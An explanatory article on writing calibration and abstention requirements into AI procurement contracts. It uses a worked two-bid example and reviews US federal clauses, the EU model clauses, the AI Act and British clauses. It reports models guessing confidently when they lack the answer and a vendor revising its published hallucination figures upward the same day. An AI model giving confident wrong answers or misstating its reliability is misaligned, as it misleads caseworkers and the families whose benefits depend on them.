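# Calibration and Abstention Requirements in Contracts for Buying AI

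## Why accuracy alone is a poor specification

A calibration requirement in a contract for buying an AI system obliges the vendor to show that the system's stated confidence matches its results. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence should be right. An abstention requirement obliges the vendor to deliver a system that declines to answer, or refers the case to a person, when its confidence is too low. Both requirements matter most for systems built on large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text, because these models can produce a fluent answer to almost any question, whether or not they have the information to answer it correctly.

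Buyers more often specify accuracy, the share of test questions that the system answers correctly. Accuracy scores a wrong answer and a declined question the same, so a vendor loses nothing when its system guesses. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this kind of grading also trains models to guess.

### Two bids for the same job

Suppose a public benefits agency wants an assistant for its caseworkers. They would type in a question about the eligibility rules, such as whether a cash gift from a relative counts as income or whether a retired client can deduct the bus fare to a clinic, and get an answer within seconds. Nava PBC, an American public benefit corporation, built a chatbot like this that explains program rules to caseworkers in plain language. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports that it was 85%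 accurate on multiple-choice questions about California's food benefits.

Suppose two vendors bid for a contract, and the agency tests both systems on the same 1,000 questions. The system in Bid A answers 900 correctly and 100 incorrectly, and never abstains. The system in Bid B answers 850 correctly and 30 incorrectly, and abstains on the other 120.

A has higher headline accuracy, the share of all test questions answered correctly, at 90% against 85% for B. But coverage, the share of questions the system answers, is 100% for A and 88% for B. Selective accuracy, the share of answered questions that are right, is therefore still 90% for A but 96.6% (850 out of 880) for B. Selective error, the share of answered questions that are wrong, is 10% for A and 3.4% for B, so an answer a caseworker gets from A is about three times as likely to be wrong as one from B.

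Suppose a wrong answer costs the agency $80 on average, including the work of reopening the case and correcting the payment, and a referral costs $8 of a policy specialist's time. For every 1,000 questions, Bid A's 100 wrong answers would cost 100 × $80 = $8,000. Bid B's 30 wrong answers and 120 referrals would cost 30 × $80 + 120 × $8 = $3,360.

| | Bid A | Bid B |
|---|---|---|
| Right / wrong / abstained | 900 / 100 / 0 | 850 / 30 / 120 |
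| Headline accuracy | 90% | 85% |
| Coverage | 100% | 88% |
| Selective accuracy | 90% | 96.6% |
| Selective error | 10% | 3.4% |
| Cost of errors and referrals | $8,000 | $3,360 |

Sending all 1,000 questions to the specialists would also cost $8,000, assuming they answer correctly. So at these prices, the system with the better accuracy score saves the agency nothing, even before counting the vendor's fee.

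The two bids could even be the same model with different settings. If B answered the 120 questions it now refers, and got 50 right and 70 wrong, its totals would equal A's. A's lead in headline accuracy would then consist of 50 lucky guesses, accompanied by 70 more wrong answers. Those errors would cost the agency $5,600, while referring all 120 questions would cost $960.

A becomes the cheaper bid if a wrong answer costs less than about 1.7 times as much as a referral. That could well be true of a tool that drafts text someone will rewrite anyway. A ratio that low is hard to believe for eligibility advice, where a wrong answer can cause a family to lose its food benefits.

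A trained caseworker who stands between the system and the client may not catch the bad answers. Gosciak and colleagues tested a similar arrangement by giving 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organizations in Los Angeles a 45-question assessment on food-benefit rules. A control group of 31 worked unaided. The other 94 saw a chatbot suggestion beside each question, and the researchers had fixed in advance which suggestions would be wrong. On the questions where wrong suggestions appeared, unaided caseworkers scored 38% on average, and a wrong suggestion lowered that by 18 percentage points. Accuracy fell most, by about two-thirds, on easy questions, which most caseworkers get right by themselves. The caseworkers also could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between the accuracy they perceived and the true accuracy was 0.04, or almost zero.

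The same experiment also partly supports bid A. Even the worst chatbots, which were right on only 53% to 73% of questions, raised caseworkers' overall scores by 8 points, because the assessment was hard and unaided caseworkers got only 49% of it right. A system that abstains withholds its good guesses along with its bad ones, which can do more harm than good if there is nobody better to ask. The researchers did not test a chatbot that abstains, so their results don't show whether bid B would gain more from withholding bad guesses than it would lose from withholding good ones. In the example, abstention is worthwhile because the withheld questions go to a specialist, at $8 each, who can answer them.

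### Accurate but badly calibrated, calibrated but useless

Abstention also depends on the system having a usable signal of when it is likely to be wrong. Calibration, which is a separate property from accuracy, helps provide that signal.

Suppose bid A's system prints a confidence figure beside every answer, and the figure is always 99%. The system is still 90% accurate, but it is badly calibrated, because a caseworker who believes the figure will expect 10 errors in 1,000 answers and will get 100. A system can also mislead this way without printing a number. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, an account of experiments with chatbots on benefits questions, warns of incorrect information "presented in a confident tone".

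If the system reports 90% confidence on every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, since 900 of the 1,000 answers are right, but the figure is useless for deciding which answers to check. The vendor can produce it by knowing only the system's average accuracy. Another system reports 97% confidence on 880 questions and gets 850 right, then reports 42% on the other 120 and gets 50 right. Its accuracy is also 90% and its calibration is just as good (to the nearest percent), but its confidence figures separate the answers worth using from the questions worth referring. Gosciak and colleagues suggest well-calibrated confidence scores as one possible remedy for caseworkers' trouble in judging a chatbot, but caution that scores may not improve accuracy where people and models make similar mistakes.

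A buyer who limits wrong answers but sets no minimum coverage has a different problem, because a system that abstains on every question would meet the limit. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, acknowledge this weakness in their own scoring, which adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for abstaining. A model that abstained on every question would have come fourth of the 36 they tested, because only three models scored above zero.

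### What the published guessing rates measure

AA-Omniscience is a factual knowledge test from Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that compares models. Its questions cover fields such as law, health and software engineering. The model has no search or other tools, and its instructions are to answer only if it is confident, since abstaining is better than answering incorrectly. A second model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

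In autumn 2026 the leading models differed widely in how often they guessed when they did not know the answer. Artificial Analysis, which calls this figure the "hallucination rate", reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Three weeks earlier, it had reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, also at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026).

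It is tempting to read 59% as "wrong 59% of the time", and that reading is mistaken. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the rate as

incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

so the denominator is the questions that the model did not answer correctly, and its correct answers do not enter at all. Bid A, which never abstains, would have a rate of 100 ÷ 100 = 100%, although nine in ten of its answers are right. Bid B would have 30 ÷ 150 = 20%.

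Converting this rate to an error rate also requires the accuracy figure. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so its 11% applies to the other 42% and comes to about 5% of all questions. Argon, with 48% correct, was wrong on about 2%. Artificial Analysis gives Opus 5.5 a net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) of 48, which, combined with its 50% rate, implies roughly 65% right and 17% wrong. As with A and B, a buyer who ranked these three models by accuracy would put Opus first and Argon last, while ranking them by fewest wrong answers would reverse the order.

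These figures are weak evidence of how an assistant for caseworkers would perform, since such a system would normally look things up in the agency's own manuals. They also can't be compared directly with older figures, because Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the test in October and dropped questions that had become too easy.

Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* is closer to the agency's task. It has 459 scenarios about SNAP, the main American food-benefit program, each with about seven expert-written criteria. The models on its leaderboard can search the web and ask follow-up questions. As of October 12, 2026, the best of them, Claude Opus 5, met 76.93% of the criteria, which Vals AI considers well short of the level needed for unsupervised use.

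The leaderboard, however, ranks models by accuracy, which doesn't reward a model for admitting what it doesn't know. In one of the published conversations, the model was asked how long leftover benefits stay on a client's card in Missouri. It explained the two methods that federal rules allow, said it could not confirm which one Missouri used, and gave the state's phone numbers. A caseworker might find that answer useful. But if a criterion asks for the state's actual method and the score is a count of criteria met, the model earns no more credit on that criterion for saying it could not confirm the method than for giving a confident wrong answer.

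### From a figure to an enforceable requirement

A public purchase usually begins with a solicitation, in which the agency invites bids and explains how it will compare them. The solicitation contains or refers to a specification, which describes what the system must do and becomes part of the contract once the agency has chosen a vendor. The agency must accept and pay for the delivered system, in one sum or in stages, only after it passes an acceptance test. If the system fails the test or falls short later, the agency can turn to remedies such as a repair at the vendor's expense, a lower price or an end to the contract.

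A poor choice of measure in the specification affects acceptance, payment and later complaints. If the agency asks only for 90% accuracy, bid A meets the specification and bid B does not. The agency must then accept A and pay for it, and it will have trouble complaining about the 100 wrong answers because its own specification allowed them.

Better vocabulary does not solve the problem by itself. "The system shall be well calibrated and shall not hallucinate" sounds stricter than an accuracy target, yet it gives the agency nothing to test. An enforceable requirement has five parts:

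1. It defines the quantity, down to the formula and the treatment of partial answers and abstentions. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and, later the same afternoon, 2%. Artificial Analysis put the same model at 50% on its own test. A vendor who promised "a hallucination rate below 5%" with that model could be keeping the promise or breaking it badly, depending on whose definition applied.

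2. It defines the set of cases. The Nava chatbot that scored 85% on all the multiple-choice questions in the study by Gosciak and colleagues would have scored between 76% and 82% on the particular sets of 45 that caseworkers saw. Nothing about the system had changed. For the agency this means fixing where the questions come from and how many of them are hard.

3. It has a pass rule, which gives the limits and the number of cases behind them. For the benefits assistant that could be a ceiling on selective error together with a floor under coverage. The number of cases matters because 3 wrong answers in 88 and 30 in 880 give the same percentage, but the larger test is much better evidence of how the system will do in service.

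4. It names the tester: the agency, the vendor or an outside laboratory. Somebody has to decide whether a vague answer counts as wrong or as an abstention, and a vendor that grades its own system has an obvious interest in the outcome.

5. It attaches a consequence to failure. The agency may withhold payment until the system passes a retest, for instance, or reduce the price, or walk away. If the contract sets a target and stops there, the two sides are left to argue about what a miss is worth after it has happened.

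## What United States federal AI clauses require

On July 23, 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires the large language models that federal agencies buy to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". The Energy Department and the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, have since written contract clauses to carry out the order, but only one of the two agencies' clauses includes the quoted words.

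The order sets out two "Unbiased AI Principles". Truth-seeking requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. Ideological neutrality forbids it from manipulating its responses in favor of ideological dogmas. Both principles apply only to federal purchases, so a state or county buying a benefits assistant like the one in the two-bid example may copy the wording but doesn't have to.

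Read strictly, the words on uncertainty apply only where the available information is incomplete or contradictory, not where reliable information exists but the model lacks it. In the earlier Missouri example, a model that had never seen the state's rule on how long leftover food benefits stay on a client's card might guess at it. Its vendor could argue that the duty to acknowledge uncertainty never arose, because reliable information on the question exists.

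The words also don't require abstention. The system in Bid A could attach "rules may change, please verify" to all 1,000 of its answers. That would acknowledge uncertainty in a sense, but it wouldn't help a caseworker tell which 100 answers were wrong.

### From the order to the contract

An executive order directs agencies, so its requirements bind a vendor only once an agency puts them in a contract. The order left the instructions for doing that to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies spend and manage. OMB's director issued them in memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The memorandum repeats the two principles and requires agencies to write compliance with them into every new solicitation for a language model. Agencies should also amend existing contracts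 where practicable, at the latest before extending them. M-26-04 supplements two memoranda from April 2025: M-25-21, on how agencies use AI, and M-25-22, on how they buy it.

M-26-04 has few mandatory requirements. Every solicitation must request the developer's acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card (a summary of how the developer built and tested the product), help materials for users, and a channel for reporting outputs that violate the principles. Cards often contain benchmark scores, but M-26-04 does not specify which ones a vendor must supply.

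All the items that come closer to measuring uncertainty are in a second, optional list for agencies that decide they need more information for their planned use. These agencies may ask how the developer has instructed the model to respond when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. They may also ask for scores on "bias, helpfulness, honesty, or accuracy when provided with ambiguous versus straightforward questions".

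That comparison could be useful. "Does a cash gift count as income?" is ambiguous if the rules treat regular and one-off gifts differently, and a good assistant would ask which kind the client received. But M-26-04 does not define the score. Suppose a vendor reports 92% accuracy on straightforward questions and 60% on ambiguous ones. The agency can't tell whether the model answered the other 40% wrongly, which would be a serious fault, or declined to answer them, which the agency may want. M-26-04 also joins the four qualities with "or", so a vendor could submit a score for helpfulness and none for honesty.

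Vought also told agencies to identify the relevant requirements as material to eligibility and payment, which roughly means important enough that a breach can justify withholding money or ending the contract. The stated purpose is to support termination when a vendor refuses to correct noncompliance the agency has identified. So the agency must first be able to show noncompliance, and a vendor that keeps trying to fix the problem will be hard to remove on this ground.

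M-26-04 expires on December 11, 2027, unless OMB's director decides otherwise. A contract signed in late 2026 with a few option years would outlast it. The vendor would still have to meet the contract's terms, but the memorandum would no longer require agencies to include those terms in new contracts.

Military departments must follow M-26-04 in their ordinary purchases. The memo does not apply to national security systems, though Vought encouraged agencies to follow it for those systems where practicable. He also pointed to separate policies for them, including the Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapon systems.

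### The Energy Department's clause

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* is a Department of Energy letter of May 8, 2026 to its contracting officers, who sign contracts on the department's behalf, with a clause attached for them to insert. The letter's definition of truth-seeking includes acknowledging uncertainty. The clause, which is the part that binds the vendor, omits this and defines a truth-seeking system as one "oriented toward generating factual, grounded, and accurate outputs with documented limitations".

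Documenting a system's limitations is a poor substitute for flagging uncertainty in individual answers. A vendor can satisfy the clause with a page in the manual that lists the subjects on which the system is less reliable. A caseworker who asks whether a particular client can deduct a bus fare would then get no warning with the answer.

The clause also omits the letter's accuracy requirement, containing neither a threshold nor a blank for one. The letter directs contracting officers to include "minimum accuracy and performance thresholds" in solicitations and statements of work, and it requires validation tests before a system goes into operation. It leaves the figure to each purchase, which is sensible for a department that buys many kinds of system. But if the contracting officer attaches the clause and forgets the threshold and tests, the vendor has warranted only that it used "reasonably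 designed processes to promote factual, grounded outputs", which it can do and still deliver a bad product.

A contracting officer who does remember the threshold may still set it on headline accuracy, and end up with Bid A.

One provision of the clause comes closer to requiring calibration than anything in M-26-04. The contractor may not design or configure the system in a way that "obscures or misrepresents the limits of the system's reliability". A system that shows 99% confidence beside every answer but is right 90% of the time arguably does this. An agency could complain on this basis, but the clause sets no threshold for misrepresentation, so the two sides would have to argue about how large a mismatch counts.

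The contractor must also verify each year that the system still complies. On request, it must supply the results of accuracy and reliability benchmarks in areas relevant to the government's use, along with tests of ambiguous versus straightforward prompts. M-26-04 connected these prompt tests with honesty and accuracy as well as bias. The clause connects them only with ideological neutrality, so a model that guesses at every ambiguous question could pass if its guesses show no political slant.

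The contractor runs these tests itself. For bias, the clause refers to "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites", so it is unclear who writes the questions.

The clause is strongest on the consequences of noncompliance. The government must accept and pay for the work only if the contractor complies. After giving the contractor written notice and time to fix the problem, the department may withhold payment, suspend particular functions, record the failure in the contractor's past-performance evaluations, or pursue termination. If the government reports "repeated or systemic" inaccurate outputs, the contractor must take reasonable corrective measures at its own expense. But the clause does not specify whether 100 wrong answers in 1,000 count as systemic.

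The letter also uses M-25-21's category of high-impact AI, which covers systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect access to essential services, among other things. A benefits assistant could qualify if caseworkers based their decisions on its answers. Before awarding a contract for a high-impact system, the Energy Department needs written agreement from the chief AI officer, as well as legal and cybersecurity reviews. Those reviewers could insist on an error limit, but the letter doesn't require them to.

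### Three versions of the GSA clause

GSA's clause 552.239-7001 has a wider reach because it applies across GSA's contracts. GSA published the first draft in March, in *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), and a second on June 17, in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). It issued the final text in late September by updating memorandum RGO-2026-01.

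That memorandum approves class deviations, which let an agency depart from its own purchasing regulation before it completes formal rulemaking. Koses (2026) explained in an earlier version of *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* that contracting officers may use such a text immediately and must use it from its effective date. They may also add it to existing contracts. The AI clause's effective date was October 19, 2026.

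The final clause covers purchases in which a language model is a material feature and government data goes into or comes out of the model, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). The clause takes precedence over conflicting terms of service, so a vendor can't use its standard user agreement to cancel the duties it imposes.

The table compares the versions on the terms that matter most for accuracy and uncertainty.

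| | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort the vendor owes | "Commercial efforts" | No qualifier: must "ensure" | "Reasonable efforts" |
| Government's own automated tests | At any time; benchmarks can stay secret | Same, but GSA must reveal them if it cites biased AI as grounds for adverse action | Right kept |
| Notice of a change that degrades truthfulness | 7 days after identifying it | 7 days, or as soon as practicable if unplanned | 7 days after identifying it |
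| Suspension of use | Until the vendor fixes performance issues | Same | At any time |
| Vendor's share of decommissioning costs | Reasonable costs, no cap | Capped at a percentage of contract value that the contracting officer sets | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

The June proposal tightened the effort standard, and the final text loosened it. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, noted that under June's unqualified "ensure" a contractor could no longer excuse a failure by pointing to its model provider's commercial practices. The final text requires the contractor to make "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model to prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. Because this is a promise about how the vendor works, a 10% error rate would not by itself breach it.

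The final sentence keeps the March draft's wording on uncertainty and places it after a second "must". Will (2026) quotes the sentence in full in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The contractor must use reasonable efforts to do the things just listed, "and must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". A buyer could argue that the reasonable-efforts qualifier doesn't apply to the second "must", which therefore creates an absolute duty. A vendor could answer that this is a drafting error, since the grammar obliges the contractor, rather than the model, to acknowledge uncertainty. The March draft also required the system to be "truthful" in answering factual questions, but the final sentence omits that word.

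GSA dropped one March term that could have made abstention harder. It barred systems from refusing to produce outputs because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". The term was aimed at policy refusal, where the vendor's usage rules forbid an answer, but it made no exception for a system that declines because it doesn't know. A vendor's rule that its system abstain below 80% confidence might well have counted as a discretionary policy. Pullin and colleagues found the ban gone from the June draft, and neither Will nor Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, mentions one in the final text.

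The right to test is the most valuable term for a buyer who cares about wrong answers. Under the March draft, the government could run its own benchmarks on the system as its staff use it, and the contractor had to provide tools to automate this. The test questions counted as government data, which the contractor could not use for training. The final clause keeps the right to test and lists truthfulness among the things the government may assess, but Zava notes that the contractor now need only make "best efforts" to provide the tools. Zava recommends testing this access during a pilot, because a demonstration on a separate copy of the model would not show how the working service behaves.

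With that access, an agency could put 1,000 benefits questions to the system and count the right, wrong and declined answers to calculate selective error and coverage. Calibration would be harder to test because none of the terms that Will and Zava describe requires the system to give a confidence figure. The agency would have to add that requirement to its order. The terms also don't set a score that the contractor must reach, so an agency that found one answer in ten to be wrong could still have to argue that this shows a lack of reasonable effort.

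The notice requirement has a similar weakness. The contractor has seven calendar days to report a material change that degrades performance or truthfulness, and must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and any negative effects. Zava points out that the seven days start when the contractor identifies the change, so the notice can arrive after the damage is done. A contractor that never measures truthfulness may also never identify a change it has to report.

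Access to successor models gives agencies more warning. Both the March draft and the final text require contractors to make reasonable efforts to let the government use a replacement alongside the existing model before the existing one is retired, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. The final text is more lenient where another company controls the retirement. A contractor that resells someone else's model must pass on the provider's notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide access to the successor as soon as it becomes available. Zava advises agencies to have a set of test cases ready so that they can use the 30 days to test the replacement.

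Suspension is the one remedy that grew stronger. In both drafts the government could stop using the system until the contractor had dealt with performance issues, and now it can stop at any time. The cost cap weakens another remedy by limiting what the contractor owes. If an agency terminates a $400,000 order for cause and spends $150,000 on shutting the system down and recovering its data, the contractor pays at most $100,000 and the agency pays the rest.

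### The objections and GSA's answer

The March draft met strong opposition. Pullin and colleagues list several complaints, including its broad scope, a ban on foreign components that covered even open-source ones, and a license for "any lawful Government purpose".

In June, GSA narrowed the license and softened the foreign ban. It also required written notice and a chance to correct the problem before termination for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Contractors thought this was better but not good enough, according to *GSA's draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms* (Robles, 2026). The Professional Services Council, a trade association for contractors, welcomed the narrower license but said the duties that would pass down to developers of open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download)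 were unworkable (PSC, 2026). Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI and to the Unbiased AI Principles, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported in August.

GSA conceded much of this in the final text. It limited the clause to AI that the government itself is buying, dropped the need to pass down the foreign-control requirements for fully open models, and removed most references to the Unbiased AI Principles. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University who had commented on the drafts, welcomed the changes in an interview for *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026). She took them as a sign of how unworkable the principles were, "both technically and contractually".

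That judgment is easier to accept for ideological neutrality than for truth-seeking. People disagree much more about what a neutral answer on abortion would look like than about whether a retired client can deduct a bus fare, and an agency can count how often a system gets questions like the bus fare one wrong or declines to answer them. GSA kept the vague words and lowered the effort that the vendor owes, though it could have kept a strict duty for such questions and defined how to measure it.

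Vague wording is also risky for vendors. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told Will that an administration with a political agenda could interpret the new accuracy sentence broadly and pressure a vendor. A vendor that had agreed to a fixed set of questions and an error limit could cite those terms in its defense. GSA's clause also still requires contractors to supply, on request, documentation and testing methods tied to "unbiased AI principles", but it no longer lists those principles.

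### How the texts measure up

The executive order by itself supplies only one of the five parts of an enforceable requirement, a consequence. It requires agencies' contracts to make the vendor pay decommissioning costs if the agency terminates the contract for noncompliance that the vendor failed to correct within a reasonable period. Later texts supply some of the other parts.

| | Quantity | Cases | Pass rule | Tester | Consequence |
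|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-26-04 | Optional scores, undefined | None | None | Vendor | Termination if the vendor refuses to correct |
| Energy letter and clause | Accuracy, undefined | "Domains relevant to the Government's use" | Letter calls for a threshold; clause has none | Vendor | Correction, withheld payment, termination |
| GSA clause, all three versions | None | Government's own benchmarks, unspecified | None | Government | Suspension; termination, with decommissioning costs |

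The most serious gap is that no clause contains a pass rule. The Energy Department's clause has the fuller set of remedies but leaves testing to the vendor, while GSA's provides for an independent tester but gives it no standard to apply. Combining the two would give an agency a test and a penalty, but no way to decide which results warrant the penalty.

An agency can fill that gap in its own statement of work, where the Energy Department's letter tells contracting officers to address accuracy. For the benefits assistant, it could require that at most 5% of the answers given be wrong and that the system answer at least 80% of questions, tested on cases the agency chooses. On the earlier figures, Bid B would meet both limits, with a selective error of 3.4% and coverage of 88%, and Bid A would fail the error limit.

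GSA itself will have another opportunity. The deviation remains in force until GSA withdraws it or writes it into the regulation through formal rulemaking, which will include a public comment period. In October, Will reported that GSA had not set dates for it.

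## Clauses and buying practice in other countries and industries

Like the American federal clauses, the European Union's model clauses for buying AI and a British set written by technology lawyers leave the performance figures blank. Buyers of face recognition and wind power forecasts faced a similar problem earlier, and their ways of specifying performance suit an AI system that can abstain or report its confidence.

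### The European Union's model clauses

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) is a working document that public bodies may attach to a contract as a schedule. It follows the EU's AI Act, whose list of high-risk uses includes evaluating whether people are eligible for essential public benefits. A European version of the caseworkers' assistant could well fall under that use, depending on how far its answers determine the outcome of cases.

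Article 8 of the clauses requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" and leaves the levels and metrics to Annex G, which contains only the instruction "Describe here the required levels of accuracy" and an empty space for the buyer to fill in. An agency that wrote "90%" there would again end up buying Bid A.

The terms on testing are more promising. Before delivery, the supplier must test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". A limit such as "at most 5% of answers wrong" would qualify, but the clauses don't define the phrase, and a supplier could also take it to mean the confidence level above which the system answers. The clauses also don't specify who chooses the thresholds. The supplier runs the tests, in the buyer's own environment if the buyer asks, and provides dated and signed reports. Delivery happens when the supplier then tells the buyer that the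 system "satisfies all agreed conditions and is ready for use".

The buyer's right to disagree and to refuse payment has to come from the main contract. In an earlier draft, *Proposal for standard contractual clauses for the procurement of Artificial Intelligence*, Naves (2023) warned users that the clauses contain no conditions on acceptance, payment or liability. The 2025 version adds no acceptance test or payment schedule.

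The procurement law scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells calls Article 8 "an empty shell" in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, and the Commission's accompanying commentary supplies little of the missing content. Sanchez-Graells had predicted of the 2023 version that buyers without much expertise would negotiate the missing terms with vendors or ask bidders to propose them, and so accept whatever terms vendors were comfortable with. The proposed remedy for the annexes is a library of worked-out options, which would take significant investment.

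The criticism is fair, but the surrounding clauses help considerably if an agency does fill in Annex G. The system must comply from delivery until the contract ends, so an error limit would still bind the vendor in the third year. The supplier must also explain why its performance metrics are appropriate, which would be hard for a vendor whose metric scores a referral to a specialist no higher than a wrong answer. The article on human oversight requires measures that help staff interpret the system's output and avoid relying on it too much. An agency could use that article's annex to require a confidence figure beside every answer.

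The buyer may audit the system once a year and after any substantial modification, either itself or through an independent auditor. It then sets a deadline for fixing any defects, and a supplier that misses the deadline is automatically in default. However, the duty to fix defects applies when the supplier has failed in its obligations "under this article", and that article only requires it to supply information and cooperate with audits. A supplier that cooperated fully could argue that the automatic default doesn't apply, even if its system got one answer in ten wrong. Replacing "this article" with "these clauses" would fix this.

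The buyer pays the auditor, and also pays the supplier's reasonable costs unless the audit finds a failure. A comparison published by the Oregon State Bar shows that a lighter version of the clauses, for systems that are not high-risk, also leaves accuracy to Annex G but has no audit article.

### What the AI Act will make vendors declare

The European Commission's *Article 15* gives the text of the EU AI Act's article on accuracy, which requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and perform consistently. Their instructions for use must declare the levels of accuracy and the metrics used. The article sets no minimum level and does not mention calibration or abstention, so Bid A's vendor could comply by declaring that its system answers 90% of test questions correctly.

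A declared figure is still useful because a buyer can write it into the specification and hold the vendor to it, but buyers will have to wait for one. Under an amending regulation that the European Union adopted in July 2026, Article 15 applies from December 2, 2027 to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. An agency that bought an assistant in early 2027 might therefore use it for more than three years before the Act required anyone to declare its accuracy.

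The model clauses let a buyer ask sooner by requiring instructions for use that state the expected accuracy, the metrics used to measure it, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. For a benefits assistant, these might include a change in the eligibility rules or a question about another state's program.

Technical standards may eventually supply a common metric, and Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage work on measurement methods. For now, they are a poor fit for buying AI assistants. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* recommends ISO/IEC TS 4213:2022 as an overview of metrics for classification, the task of sorting cases into fixed categories. A planned replacement will also cover systems that predict numbers, group similar items or make recommendations. An assistant that writes free-text answers and refers some questions to a specialist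 doesn't fit neatly into any of these types.

### The customer's terms and the vendor's

The Society for Computers & Law's *Artificial Intelligence Contractual Clauses* (2023) sets out two versions of a contract side by side, with comments. One favors a customer who is having a system built or adapted, and the other favors a supplier selling a ready-made product. The society, a British association of technology lawyers, wrote them with the law of England and Wales in mind.

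In the customer's version, both parties carry out acceptance testing "in accordance with Schedule [♦]", with the schedule number left blank. The comment beside it warns that the usual software concepts of acceptance "are unlikely to be applicable", because an AI system needs monitoring and testing throughout its use. This is partly right. Conventional software either calculates a deduction correctly or doesn't, so a tester can check it one function at a time. A language model that answers one question about bus fares correctly may get the next one wrong. That is a reason to test a large sample, set a limit on errors and test again later, but it doesn't justify paying for a system that has never passed a test.

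Elsewhere the comments advise the parties to express requirements as measurable outcomes, because general promises of "fitness for purpose" are too vague for managing a contract. They also suggest asking whether the system can report on its own performance criteria. These recommendations are very close to what the blank schedule needs. The supplier then warrants that the system meets the criteria in the specification, so a limit on selective error written there would have legal force.

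One optional term in the customer's version would be especially useful for calibration, which nobody can check without a record of the confidence figures. It lets the parties list the information that the system must log. If the system fails to log it, or the supplier won't give reasonable access to it, a court would presume that the missing information supported the customer unless the supplier proved otherwise (a "rebuttable presumption"). Suppose the agency's list includes each question, the confidence figure, and whether the system answered or abstained. If the agency then complained that the system had been answering at 42% confidence when it should have referred the question, a supplier with no logs would have to disprove the complaint. The agency would still have to prove that the breach caused it a loss, and how large that loss was.

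The supplier's version is a better guide to what an agency will find in a vendor's standard terms. It has no acceptance test, and the supplier warrants only that the system will operate "materially in accordance with the Specification". A comment advises suppliers to define and limit the expected performance precisely. The customer acknowledges that nobody has trained or tested the system for the customer's particular use. The supplier may update the system without notice, so the agency may later be using a different model from the one it tried. The Society for Computers & Law says that such terms transfer a very significant risk to the customer. It suggests borrowing the other version's testing clause when a ready-made system needs a test.

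Vendors are much more willing to make numerical promises about uptime, the share of time that a service is available. Suppose a vendor promises 99.9% uptime in each calendar month and a 10% credit on the monthly fee if it falls short. In a 30-day month, this allows about 43 minutes of downtime. The promise has a defined quantity, a set of cases (every minute of the month), a pass rule, a consequence and a tester, usually the vendor's own monitoring. Bid A could meet it while giving 100 wrong answers in every 1,000, because a service that gives wrong answers still counts as available.

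| | Quantity | Cases | Pass rule | Tester | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU model clauses | Blank annex | Test data, for the parties to describe | Thresholds required, none given | Supplier first; buyer or outside auditor later | Repair by a deadline, then default |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Provider's choice, declared | None | "Appropriate level" | Not specified | Fines, but nothing owed to the buyer |
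| British clauses, customer's version | Blank schedule | Blank schedule | Blank schedule | Both parties | Claim for breach of warranty |
| British clauses, supplier's version | Whatever the specification contains | None | "Materially" meets the specification | None | Claim for breach of warranty |
| Uptime promise in the example | Minutes available | Every minute of the month | At least 99.9% | Vendor | 10% credit |

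Neither these AI clauses nor the American federal ones set a figure for calibration, selective error or coverage. Other texts may, including British and Australian government contracts, individual vendors' terms, and standards such as IEEE 3119, which covers AI procurement.

### Face recognition: fix one error and compare the other

A buyer who wants to fill in the blank could start with how face recognition systems are compared. At an automated passport gate, the system compares the traveler's face with the passport photograph and produces a similarity score. The gate opens if the score is above a threshold; otherwise, the traveler goes to an officer.

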